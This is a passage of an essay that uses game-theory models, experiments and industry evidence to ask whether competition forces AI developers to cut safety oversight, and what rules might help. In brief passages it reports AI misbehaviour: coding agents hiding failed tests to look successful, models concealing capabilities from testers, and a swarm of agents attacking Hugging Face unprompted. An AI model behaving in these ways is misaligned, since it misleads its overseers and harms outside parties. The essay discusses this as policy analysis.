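Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the main commercial prize, and *π* is that prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, a *κ* of 7.5% and half the value in the prize, the first term is 0.75 and the second is 7.5. The first is three times the discount rate because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The second reflects that a lab that delays improves its rivals' odds of winning the prize. A racing lab will therefore refuse any month of delay that lowers the hazard by less than about 8.3 points, which is 33 times the threshold for labs acting together.

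Gan looks at how long labs take to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human scientists in every field. Three racing labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under one rule for all three, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Four racing labs take under 15 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe. Two take nearly 28 months, with a 53% chance.

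These figures can't show that labs will race. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the value of *κ* that would make labs race at the speed he had assumed. He calculates how strong the contest for the prize must be if labs go that fast. Impatience and the shared hazard alone would explain only a much slower race.

### Releasing before testing

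Choi and colleagues study two firms with similar AI products that may or may not be safe. Each firm decides whether to release its product now or spend another period testing it. A safe product earns profits, while an unsafe one brings a penalty, after which the firm can withdraw it. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its rival enters later.

Suppose there is a 55% chance that a product is unsafe, a safe product earns 1 per period from the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its maker 1. Releasing now loses 0.10 on average (0.45 minus 0.55). If testing would catch every fault, the two firms together would do best to wait.

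But if the first firm to release keeps 90% of the market instead of half, the extra 40% matters only when both products turn out safe, because an unsafe rival would leave the market anyway. If the two products' risks are independent, both are safe about 20% of the time, so going first is worth 0.08. That is less than the 0.10 it costs, so a firm won't go early alone. If its rival is also releasing early, the two split the early losses as well as the early market. Going early then costs each firm only 0.05, which is less than the 0.08 it gains. Both firms waiting and both firms rushing are therefore stable outcomes, and Choi and colleagues attribute the rush to fear of missing out.

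The result changes if the products are alike, as they may well be when developers build on the same methods. With a correlation of one half between the risks, both products are safe about 33% of the time and going first is worth 0.13. Each firm then releases early whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both waited, which makes this a race to the bottom in the strict sense. If the first mover kept only 60% of the market, going first would be worth 0.03 at most, and both firms would wait.

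### When the models point the other way

Competition can also make firms delay releases when releasing would be more profitable. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms learn whether a product is safe once it is on the market, and if their products are alike, one firm's release teaches the other a great deal about its own product. When testing is unreliable, each firm may therefore prefer to let the other release first. Sometimes neither releases, even though they would earn more in total if both did. But waiting can be best for society when an unsafe product would do great harm.

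If the risk is high enough, competition no longer affects when firms release. When the two periods count equally and the penalty for an unsafe product equals the profit from a safe one, no firm releases early once the chance that the product is unsafe passes about 73%, and a single owner of both firms would not release early either.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also lowers the risk of disaster, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety. Cutting computing power in an industry with few firms could therefore make it more dangerous.

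Much depends on what happens if both sides hold back. In the two-developer game, low oversight is worth the same to a developer whether its rival is careful or not. That changes if a single reckless developer can ruin everyone. In the earlier race for AGI, with its 50% chance of catastrophe, a firm would join if its rival was racing but wouldn't start alone, because reaching AGI is worth −25 and doing nothing is worth 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag if he can rely on the other.

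*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the point at which a race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. If winning has value *W* and a catastrophe does harm *D*, racing against a rival that holds back is worthwhile only when the chance of catastrophe is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 100/250, or 40%, in the AGI example, and 10% for someone who thinks a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. A leader who says there is a 10% to 20% chance of AI destroying humanity, and who thinks that outcome would be much worse than losing a race, is therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma by their own account.

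Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result for two firms that can change speed at any moment. The firms care only about profits, which a disaster would end permanently. Both face that risk whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, which advances at a steady pace. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both stable. When it is high, only restraint is stable, and the leading firm pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds.

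*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models a race between two firms in which a firm that stops can't start again. If firms notice immediately when a rival stops, and the risk is high enough, they stop at a definite point. If they notice too slowly, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Such outcomes also exist if each firm has too little trust that the other is rational.

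*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it, and argues that the prospect of a shared catastrophe wouldn't deter them. The two papers seem to disagree largely about what the winner gets. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that pauses keeps earning and can speed up again if its rival does. But if the winner gains a decisive and permanent advantage, a firm that pauses may never get another chance.

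Even the more hopeful of these results are only slightly reassuring about oversight, because they depend on a shared risk large enough to frighten the firms themselves. A company deciding whether to drop one monitor from a coding agent will probably see almost no extra risk of its own ruin, and in the same models, low risk leads to a race.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) is about more ordinary failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. In the paper, one provider supplies a model to several competing businesses, which bear the cost of its mistakes. A business with fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Competition therefore leads businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. The provider, however, may spend too little, because it can't charge for all the benefit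 it creates.

Here competition for customers favours safety because the buyer of a model bears the losses from its errors and making the model safer never makes it less useful. If safety never reduced usefulness in the two-developer game, capability would be 100 with either level of oversight. A developer would then gain no share by choosing low oversight and would still pay 6 more, so it would choose high oversight at any *k*. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and his result applies to the kind of safety that helps a developer win, which Dafoe suggested setting aside for that reason.

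### What the results rest on

The most important assumption is how much a small lead is worth. In Gan's scenario, labs put half their computing power into making AI more capable. If a lead were worth half as much, they would put in 8%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49% instead of 75%. If it were worth twice as much, they would put in 95%, the most the model allows. Evidence on how readily customers and investors move between developers would therefore help settle the argument more than another model would.

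The models also provide less evidence about oversight than their conclusions might suggest. Most of them concern speed, spending on safety or the date of a release, and a developer could move fast while keeping a monitor running. Gan fixes safety research at 5% of computing power and leaves customer revenue out of the labs' aims, so his results do not show that customers would leave over a few points of capability. His labs also choose one level of effort and keep to it, so they cannot respond to rivals in the ways that sustain restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

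*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on whether people behave as the models assume. Its 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

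The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. In a further look at the data, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Because the researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, the results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. The players were also individuals in a short game, not companies.

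Still, the players' response to their opponents is interesting because the simplest models leave it out. In the two-developer game, a developer's best level of oversight doesn't depend on its rival's choice. If executives react to each other as these players did, one developer's visible cut in oversight could lead others to cut theirs, even where *k* is below 1.2 and they would do better not to.

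## The case that developers still choose

In the two-developer game, low oversight wins customers because buyers consider only capability. Real buyers also want a system that follows instructions. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has also given developers powerful incentives to build better tools for aligning those models.

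His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor. An AI agent puts a model through realistic scenarios and tries to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery or help with misuse, and another model scores the result. During 2025, misalignment scores fell sharply while capabilities rose. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all improved, though xAI's didn't follow the trend.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was a lot more aligned than the company's models from May. Opus 4.5, from November, was more aligned still, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with it. With simple methods (some extra training examples, prompts and synthetic data), Anthropic cut one kind of misbehaviour by AI agents to almost nothing.

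Work like this can also bring in money. According to Fortune (2026), many of the steps Anthropic took against catastrophic risks also made its models more reliable and controllable, which helped it sell to big companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes similar commercial pressure in *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (2025). In his account, customers get upset when a model is untrustworthy, a chief executive promises fixes on a Sunday, and once one company finds a fix, its rivals hurry to find their own.

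Demand of this kind makes low oversight less profitable. Suppose buyers value the safer product's lower chance of failure as much as 3 points of capability. To them, the developer with low oversight then leads by 2 points instead of 5. Low oversight therefore pays only if 2*k* is more than 6, so *k* must be above 3 instead of 1.2. At *k* = 2, both developers would choose high oversight even if they cared only about money.

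### Reliability that buyers can see

The weak point is that buyers reward what they notice. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models as pursuing something like "apparent task success". A coding agent that hides a failed test looks as good as one that passed it until somebody checks. A buyer who trusts the agent because of its good audit scores may do less of this checking, which is a form of oversight.

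The audits also depend on oversight. Leike says alignment is still in "easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel more like improving a score that nobody can inspect or fully trust. A developer could therefore keep improving its scores, even as they became less meaningful, while making its models harder to read. Customers who want reliable software give it little reason to avoid doing so.

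Rinehart himself says the trend is not guaranteed to continue after the next big jump in capability. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also describes more capable models as better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

xAI is awkward for the market argument but helpful to the wider case for choice. It faced much the same demand as its rivals and got different results. Leike adds that the ease of steering models works both ways, and that making an evil version of Claude would be pretty easy. If developers can change a model's behaviour this cheaply, a lot depends on what they want it to be.

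Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, worries about developers that don't want much safety. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025) argues that we are only as safe as the least safe model, so researchers should look for safety techniques good enough to be a competitive advantage, which even a careless developer would want.

### Room to choose

A developer may be able to maintain oversight that buyers don't reward. If buyers look only at capability, as in the earlier case, low oversight at *k* = 2 gains 10 points of market share and adds 6 to the expected cost of failure.

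Suppose one developer's leaders weigh a failure at 800 instead of 400. For them, low oversight adds 12 to the expected loss (16 instead of 4). That is more than the 10 points of share, so they choose high oversight whatever their rival does. If a failure also makes outsiders lose 1,600, leaders reach 800 by giving outsiders' losses only a quarter of the weight they give their own company's, and any weight above a sixth is enough for them to choose high oversight.

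Their decision also lowers the total risk. If their rival keeps low oversight, the two developers' chances of failure add up to 2.5% instead of 4%. If each developer's chance of failure grows in proportion to its number of customers, the total is 2.8%, because some customers have moved to the riskier product.

Against a careless rival, such a developer still ends up with only 38 in money, which is too little to survive if it needs 40, as assumed earlier. If it needs only 35, it has 3 points of slack and can keep choosing high oversight for as long as its leaders like.

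Anthropic's 2026 IPO filing suggests that a leading developer can have a lot of slack. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of the year the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After marketing and partners' fees, it kept 66 cents. But research and training took most of its computing power, and a developer can't cut those far without falling behind.

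Customers also wanted more than Anthropic had the computing power to supply. Losing a few of them over a more cautious product might cost it little, because others are waiting. But a monitor also needs computing power, so in a shortage it displaces paying work. At the end of June, only two companies other than banks held more cash than Anthropic, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*.

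Anthropic's founders are also hard to remove. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the seven jointly own a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The board therefore can't easily replace them for accepting lower profits, which weakens the kind of selection that favours ruthless chief executives.

Anthropic has $900.9 billion of long-term commitments, mostly for computing. To pay for them, it needs its annual revenue to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars, but growth slowed in the third quarter. Its leaders chose to make these commitments, which now leave them less freedom to choose.

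Anthropic doesn't have a large lead either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the company struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI), and that it won't slow down alone. So the evidence that Anthropic could accept lower margins is much clearer than any evidence that it could accept delays.

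### Same market, different practices

Similar companies differ in their safety practices, which suggests that competition doesn't dictate them. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked a panel of experts to grade nine developers. Scores ranged from 2.66 out of 4.3 for Anthropic to 0.33 for Mistral. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

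The companies differ in size and resources as well as values, and many of the 37 indicators cover measures that take little effort. The Future of Life Institute lists improvements that would take "relatively modest effort", such as publishing a full safety framework or removing OpenAI executives' power to override their safety advisers. Grades for information sharing ranged from B+ to D-. In existential safety, which covers preparation for the most extreme risks, no company got more than a D+ and six of the nine failed. This is roughly what one would expect if leaders choose freely when safety takes little effort and competition limits them when it takes more, although the low grades could also mean that nobody yet knows how to do better.

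*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%.

Each of those better practices already appears in at least one company's policy, so it is hard to argue that competition rules out any one of them, though adopting all of them together might be expensive. The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and the best practices combined would have earned 75%. Only G42, an Abu Dhabi company, had a formal risk committee of managers, and pressure from customers can hardly explain why a developer lacks one. However, Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which companies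 may not keep.

### What a safety budget buys

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research separates how much a developer gives up for safety from what it gets in return. His model, described in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), gives each developer a safety budget, which is how much usefulness it is willing or able to sacrifice for safety. People who want more safety can try to increase the budget or to get more safety from the same budget by lowering the alignment tax.

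The model fits two kinds of developer, one of which Shlegeris calls the "rushed reasonable developer". This developer shares the beliefs and values of people worried about safety but is in a hurry, perhaps because a rival is a year behind and it thinks letting the rival catch up would be disastrous. It has to weigh the risk that its own AI causes a catastrophe against the risk that somebody else causes one if it moves too slowly. Better evidence about either risk helps it weigh them. Faster progress can also lead it to spend more on safety if each further gain in capability is worth less to it than the last. Shlegeris thinks this effect is weak because advances spread between companies.

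The other case is "limited political will", where the developer cares less about the risk, but people who care more have some leverage over the developer. For example, valuable employees might threaten to quit. The most efficient bargain is for the company to limit the total burden it will accept and let those employees pick the changes. They will pick the ones that reduce risk most for the burden they impose.

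Such a budget might be tiny. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Shlegeris imagines ten worried employees at a company that claims to care about AI risk but does little about it. They get 3% of its computing power, and the company drops any of their measures that get in colleagues' way. Some commenters found even this optimistic. One thought 0.3% was likelier and said that almost no useful measure would leave everybody else's work unchanged.

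Even when competition lets developers give up only a little usefulness for oversight, it matters a lot which measures they choose. Suppose a developer can give up at most 10 points of usefulness and has four measures to choose from. The numbers are invented, and the total benefit is the sum of the benefits of the measures chosen.

| Measure | Usefulness given up | Serious incidents prevented |
|---|---|---|
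| Monitor the company's own AI agents | 4 | 12 |
| Require approval for risky actions | 6 | 9 |
| Block more offensive answers | 5 | 1 |
| Run a public certification scheme | 5 | 2 |

The first two measures prevent 21 incidents and the last two prevent 3, for the same 10 points. So even if rivals and customers fixed the size of the budget, people inside the company could still prevent seven times as many incidents by choosing the first pair over the last.

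Pressure for safety may well lead developers to choose the wrong measures. Shlegeris thinks his model breaks down when that pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. If a company wants to calm critical employees who haven't thought much about the risks, it will choose the cheapest measure that calms them. Outside assessors have to concentrate on dangers they can explain to their audience. Regulators have to name measures in advance and prefer ones they can verify, and companies will lobby to change the list. The public might well ask for the last two measures in the table because it never sees the company's own agents.

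A legal limit on the yearly risk of an AI takeover would avoid this in theory, because a company could choose the cheapest way to meet it. Shlegeris doubts that any government will set such a limit at a level that matters. He expects companies to run risks of around 10% or 20% a year, and thinks a government that believed those figures would do something far more drastic. If a company reported that it was safely below a strict limit, he would suspect the risk assessment.

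A developer can therefore make a real choice without choosing an option on the frontier. People's values did affect the result, since different employees or voters would have won different measures from the company, but the company may still have ended up with a dominated option, like C in the coding-agent example. An accurate chart would directly help a rushed reasonable developer. For other developers, it would help only if the people putting pressure on the company understood it and changed their demands. Shlegeris suggests judging measures partly by how easy they are to explain and verify, and favouring ones that still work when a company isn't very sincere about them.

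How much is at stake depends on whether effort reduces the risk. Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, thinks it does, and in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* he describes the risk as "very elastic to how much people try".

### Racing to the top

One developer's choice matters more if others copy it. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. It hoped others would copy the policy and start a "race to the top", in which companies have reasons to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them.

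When Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy, it reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the original, and that some companies had added similar filters against help with biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* agrees with Anthropic that voluntary frameworks also helped shape later laws in California, New York and the European Union. If so, the 2023 decision passes the difference test quite well.

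Adler is less impressed. Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's, and he points out that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. He wants a minimum standard as well. The race may also have had less effect than people think, since many of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied published their frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

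Companies have mostly copied safety measures that were practical for them to adopt. Anthropic says it introduced its current safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but that those it had planned for more powerful models might be impossible without collective action. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* describes the same division in September 2026. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But Amodei wanted coordination between companies and help from governments to limit the pace of AI progress.

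### The comparison with aviation

Airlines compete fiercely on thin margins, yet flying is extremely safe. Will Hunt, then at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how the aviation industry was adopting AI. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, reports that Hunt found a gentle race to the top and little evidence that competition would override safety. Companies were using AI for maintenance forecasts and route planning before giving it anything close to full control of a flight. They invested in testing without being told to and were open about their mistakes.

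But the aviation companies were also strictly regulated. In an article for Fortune (2020), Hunt explained that aircraft certification examines every possible input and output, which is often impossible for an AI model. Companies knew that new rules were coming, and most were reluctant to invest heavily in products that might not comply. Their caution is therefore poor evidence of what they would have done without a regulator.

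A shared reputation gives airlines another reason to be careful, because a crash puts people off flying with any airline. But as in the two-developer game, shared harm alone may not make companies more careful. Aviation seems to have dealt with this partly through a custom against competing on safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. An AI developer that advertises its safety to win customers from rivals does what this custom forbids.

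Aviation also learned from crashes that everybody could see. In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, Higgins (2025) counts about 185,000 deaths in civil aviation accidents, but puts the risk of dying on a US airline over the five years before he wrote at almost zero. According to Gupta, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes led to huge fines, lost contracts and lasting damage to reputation.

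Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can rely on learning in this way. Some accidents might be irreversible, capabilities may improve faster than safeguards, and a model might hide what it can do from its testers. Developers may also learn little from less dramatic failures. Investigators know when an aircraft has crashed, but a company that runs its agents without a monitor may never learn which harmful actions one would have caught.

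## The case that only a shared choice is real

No airline can win passengers by skipping inspections, because regulators require every airline to do them. Some people want a similar arrangement for AI. They accept that one developer's restraint may achieve little, since customers can move to a rival, but they think people could still make a real choice by setting a level of oversight for every developer.

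The two-developer game shows why this view is appealing. With *k* at 2, each developer ends up with 42 if both choose low oversight and 48 if both choose high. They have to switch from low to high together, because a developer that chooses high alone ends up with only 38.

Competition doesn't settle whether both developers should move to high oversight. If they do, the total chance of a failure drops from 4% to 1%. That saves the developers 12 in total and, if each failure also costs outsiders 1,600, saves outsiders 48. But customers get products with a capability of 95 instead of 100. The move is worth making unless customers together value each of the 5 lost points at more than 12. Whoever sets the rule therefore has to decide how much capability is worth, which is the kind of question the plan leaves to people.

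### Amodei's three essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for shared rules in three essays in 2026. He thinks one company's restraint has some value. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he reports that when recruits say they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually take more interest in it. But he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and he asked in each essay for more binding rules than in the last.

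Anthropic had focused on transparency laws, partly because detailed rules written too early could easily miss the real dangers. In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US regulate AI more like it regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

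By September Amodei wanted developers to slow down as well. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states.

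The essay of 30 November outlined a law. As quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, it would let the government block the training and internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. It would also impose a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait. (Anthropic has started a shorter wait of its own.)

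Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, supports the waiting period but thinks it is too short. He estimates that if it applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both figures are very uncertain. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress.

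### Four ways to change the game

At *k* = 2, a developer that chooses low oversight gains 10 points of market share and adds 6 to its expected cost, for a net gain of 4. A remedy has to remove either that net gain or the option of choosing low oversight.

| Remedy | What it takes at *k* = 2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for low oversight | More than 4 | It cancels the gain of 4 |
| Liability for failures | A failure costs its developer more than about 667, up from 400 | Low oversight adds 1.5% to the chance of failure, and 1.5% of 667 is 10 |
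| Cheaper oversight | High oversight gives up fewer than 3 points of capability, down from 5 | A lead of 3 points brings only 6 in market share |
| Floor | Nobody may choose low oversight | Both developers get 48 |

A penalty deters developers only if they expect to pay it. If inspectors catch one offender in five, the fine has to be above 20. Regulators may also know less about the danger than the companies do. Choi and colleagues cite Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who found that an ordinary tax on harm is not enough because regulators can't observe what developers believe about the risk. They recommend separate rules for testing a system and for releasing it.

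A developer's loss from a failure would reach 667 if it were liable for only a sixth of the 1,600 that the failure costs outsiders. But a company can't pay more than it has. If the most it could lose were 500, low oversight would add only 7.5 to its expected cost and would still be worth choosing, whatever a court awarded. That limit matters most for catastrophes. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants to keep existing liability but thinks it isn't enough alone, a view Mowshowitz shares.

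Choi and colleagues also treat liability as only the first step. They don't make a developer pay for all the harm of an unsafe product, because the developer doesn't receive all the benefit of a safe one. If society gains 4 from a product for every 1 that its developer earns, the developer should bear a quarter of the harm. In the two-developer game, where a failure does 2,000 of harm in total, that rule gives a liability of 500. The developers would then be better off if both chose high oversight, but each would still choose low oversight, so something besides liability has to deal with the competition between them.

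For that second step, Choi and colleagues suggest weakening the advantage of being first, for instance by supporting models that anyone can download and run. They also suggest giving universities more computing power and data, so that developers don't all build on the same methods and share the same faults. They doubt governments can change these conditions enough, and think direct rules on risky releases may be necessary.

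Reducing the loss from high oversight is the only remedy in the table that needs no government. If research cut that loss from 5 points to 2, both developers would choose high oversight out of financial self-interest. But how far the loss must fall depends on competitive pressure, *k*, as do the required penalty and liability. At *k* = 4, the loss would have to be below 1.5 points, the penalty above 14 and the liability above about 1,333. A regulator who doesn't know *k* can easily set a penalty too low. The size of a floor doesn't depend on *k*, although the temptation to evade it does.

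### A rival outside the rule

Suppose the oversight floor applies to only one of the two developers. That developer gets 38 and its rival gets 52. If a developer needs 40 to train its next model, the rule forces out the more careful developer, and its customers go to the rival with low oversight.

A lead makes a one-sided rule much easier to accept. If the unbound rival is 10 points behind in capability, the bound developer gets 58 with high oversight and 62 with low. It gives up the same 4, but it stays ahead and well above 40.

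Amodei's argument about China depends on a lead of this kind. According to WPXI, he thinks the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A rule for all the US companies would therefore cover each company's closest rivals. To protect the lead over China, he wants tighter controls on chip exports.

His best-known claim, written in September, is that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". The Los Angeles Times account shows that he was describing an international limit on AI that improves itself, which he compared with Cold War treaties that capped missiles on both sides. If both sides slow down, neither has to give up much of its relative position. The claim doesn't show that one side could slow down alone.

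ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* looks at that harder case and is fairly optimistic. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow US work closely. They follow it by training on the outputs of US models, copying methods that US companies have already proved, and sometimes stealing secrets. If US companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have fewer of them to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on US computing power or on automated research would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it.

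Lifland objects that a lead of a few months isn't enough if making AI safe takes many years, so he thinks the US probably needs an agreement with China.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* doubts that such an agreement could copy the missile treaties. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering ordinary questions. The column also describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leading country may pause while the country behind it races. In that model, the trailing country stops racing when it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If so, export controls would gain time without giving China a reason to stop.

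### Who gains from the rules

Critics argue, more simply, that leading developers ask for regulation to protect their own position. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, complained that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would set the standards and the speed limit. He particularly disliked the proposal to exempt those labs from competition law so that they could reach an agreement. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argued that regulation lets labs with large legal teams write the rules and shut everyone else out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Chinese newspaper Global Times accused the US of seeking "regulatory monopolies", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

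The economist George Stigler made the standard argument for this suspicion, which is that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. A small change to the game shows how that could happen here. If compulsory testing costs every developer 3, the two leaders get 45 each under the floor, which is still better than 42, but a newcomer that expected to make 2 now stays out. Amodei's threshold would exempt companies that train small models, but a newcomer would have to pay the full cost once it was large enough to challenge the leaders.

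Still, the leaders' profit doesn't prove that they are insincere or that the rule is a sham. The floor raises each developer from 42 to 48 even if testing costs nothing and newcomers are free to enter. Companies would ask for rules whether they were caught in a real race to the bottom or wanted to keep out competitors. A more useful test is whether a rule forbids something the leaders currently do. Mowshowitz worries that it might not, because a company could game a compulsory risk report and the major developers already test their models before release. Such a rule would burden newcomers without changing the leaders' oversight.

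Keeping out newcomers could even make the race safer, since the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model falls when fewer labs race. But protecting the leaders for that reason would also put a very powerful technology in fewer hands.

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. That is a little unfair, since the June essay limits the government's power to the four dangers and calls for safeguards against political favouritism, and the November essay calls for a defined administrative process. But these safeguards don't specify how much risk officials should accept. Lifland expects judgements to be disputed under any procedure because the science of assessing these risks is so immature.

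### Promises with penalties

Developers might also bind themselves to safety commitments. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing for a large prize. A safe team pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves at speed *s*, but risks a disaster that would destroy its gains. Over time, teams copy whichever strategies do best.

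Two unsafe teams finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones, but they keep their gains only with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk of disaster. When the prize is large, they do better than two safe teams if *s*(1 − *p*) is more than 1. If *s* is 1.5, this is true for risks below about 33%. At risks above about 78%, teams learn to be safe without any rules. Between these two levels, teams would do better if both were safe, but they learn to be unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that only this middle range needs rules. They leave out harm to outsiders, though, and including it would make safety the better choice at lower risks too.

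A regulator often won't know which range an industry is in. If it punishes all unsafe behaviour, it also slows down races where speed does more good than harm. Han and colleagues therefore let teams promise in advance to be safe, and the promise takes effect only if both make it. A team that promises and then cheats is slowed down as a punishment, but one that openly refuses to promise is not.

In the simulations, teams that openly refused to promise to act safely dominated when the risk was low. At the lower end of the middle range of risk, the most successful teams made the promise, kept it and punished cheats. A rival couldn't take advantage of these teams by refusing, because they also acted unsafely when there was no agreement. When punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. An outside institution could do the punishing with similar results.

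The same device works in the two-developer game. Suppose each developer can sign a promise to choose high oversight if its rival signs too, with a penalty of more than 4 for breaking it. If the rival signs, a developer gets 48 by signing and 42 by refusing. If the rival refuses, the promise never takes effect and the developer gets 42 either way, so signing can't hurt. Without the penalty, a developer would do best to sign and then cheat, getting 52.

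If a third developer will never sign, a promise that depends on everyone signing will never take effect. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this objection to Anthropic's earlier offer to slow down if all its rivals did, calling the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept". A promise could instead take effect once developers with most of the market had signed, but they would then lose customers to whoever stayed out, as they would under a law that didn't bind everyone.

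### Paying the inspectors

In his June essay, Amodei would allow private companies to do the testing if the government authorised and inspected them. This is a version of regulatory markets, a proposal in which governments set safety targets and developers buy the services of competing private regulators. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies how governments should pay those regulators.

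Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch gives them little reason to invest in better tests. If better detection makes developers behave safely, the regulators catch nobody and earn nothing. Bova and colleagues instead recommend a scheme called vigilant incentives, in which the government pays a regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. The government then needs a way to find out what its regulators have missed, such as a second team that repeats a sample of their tests.

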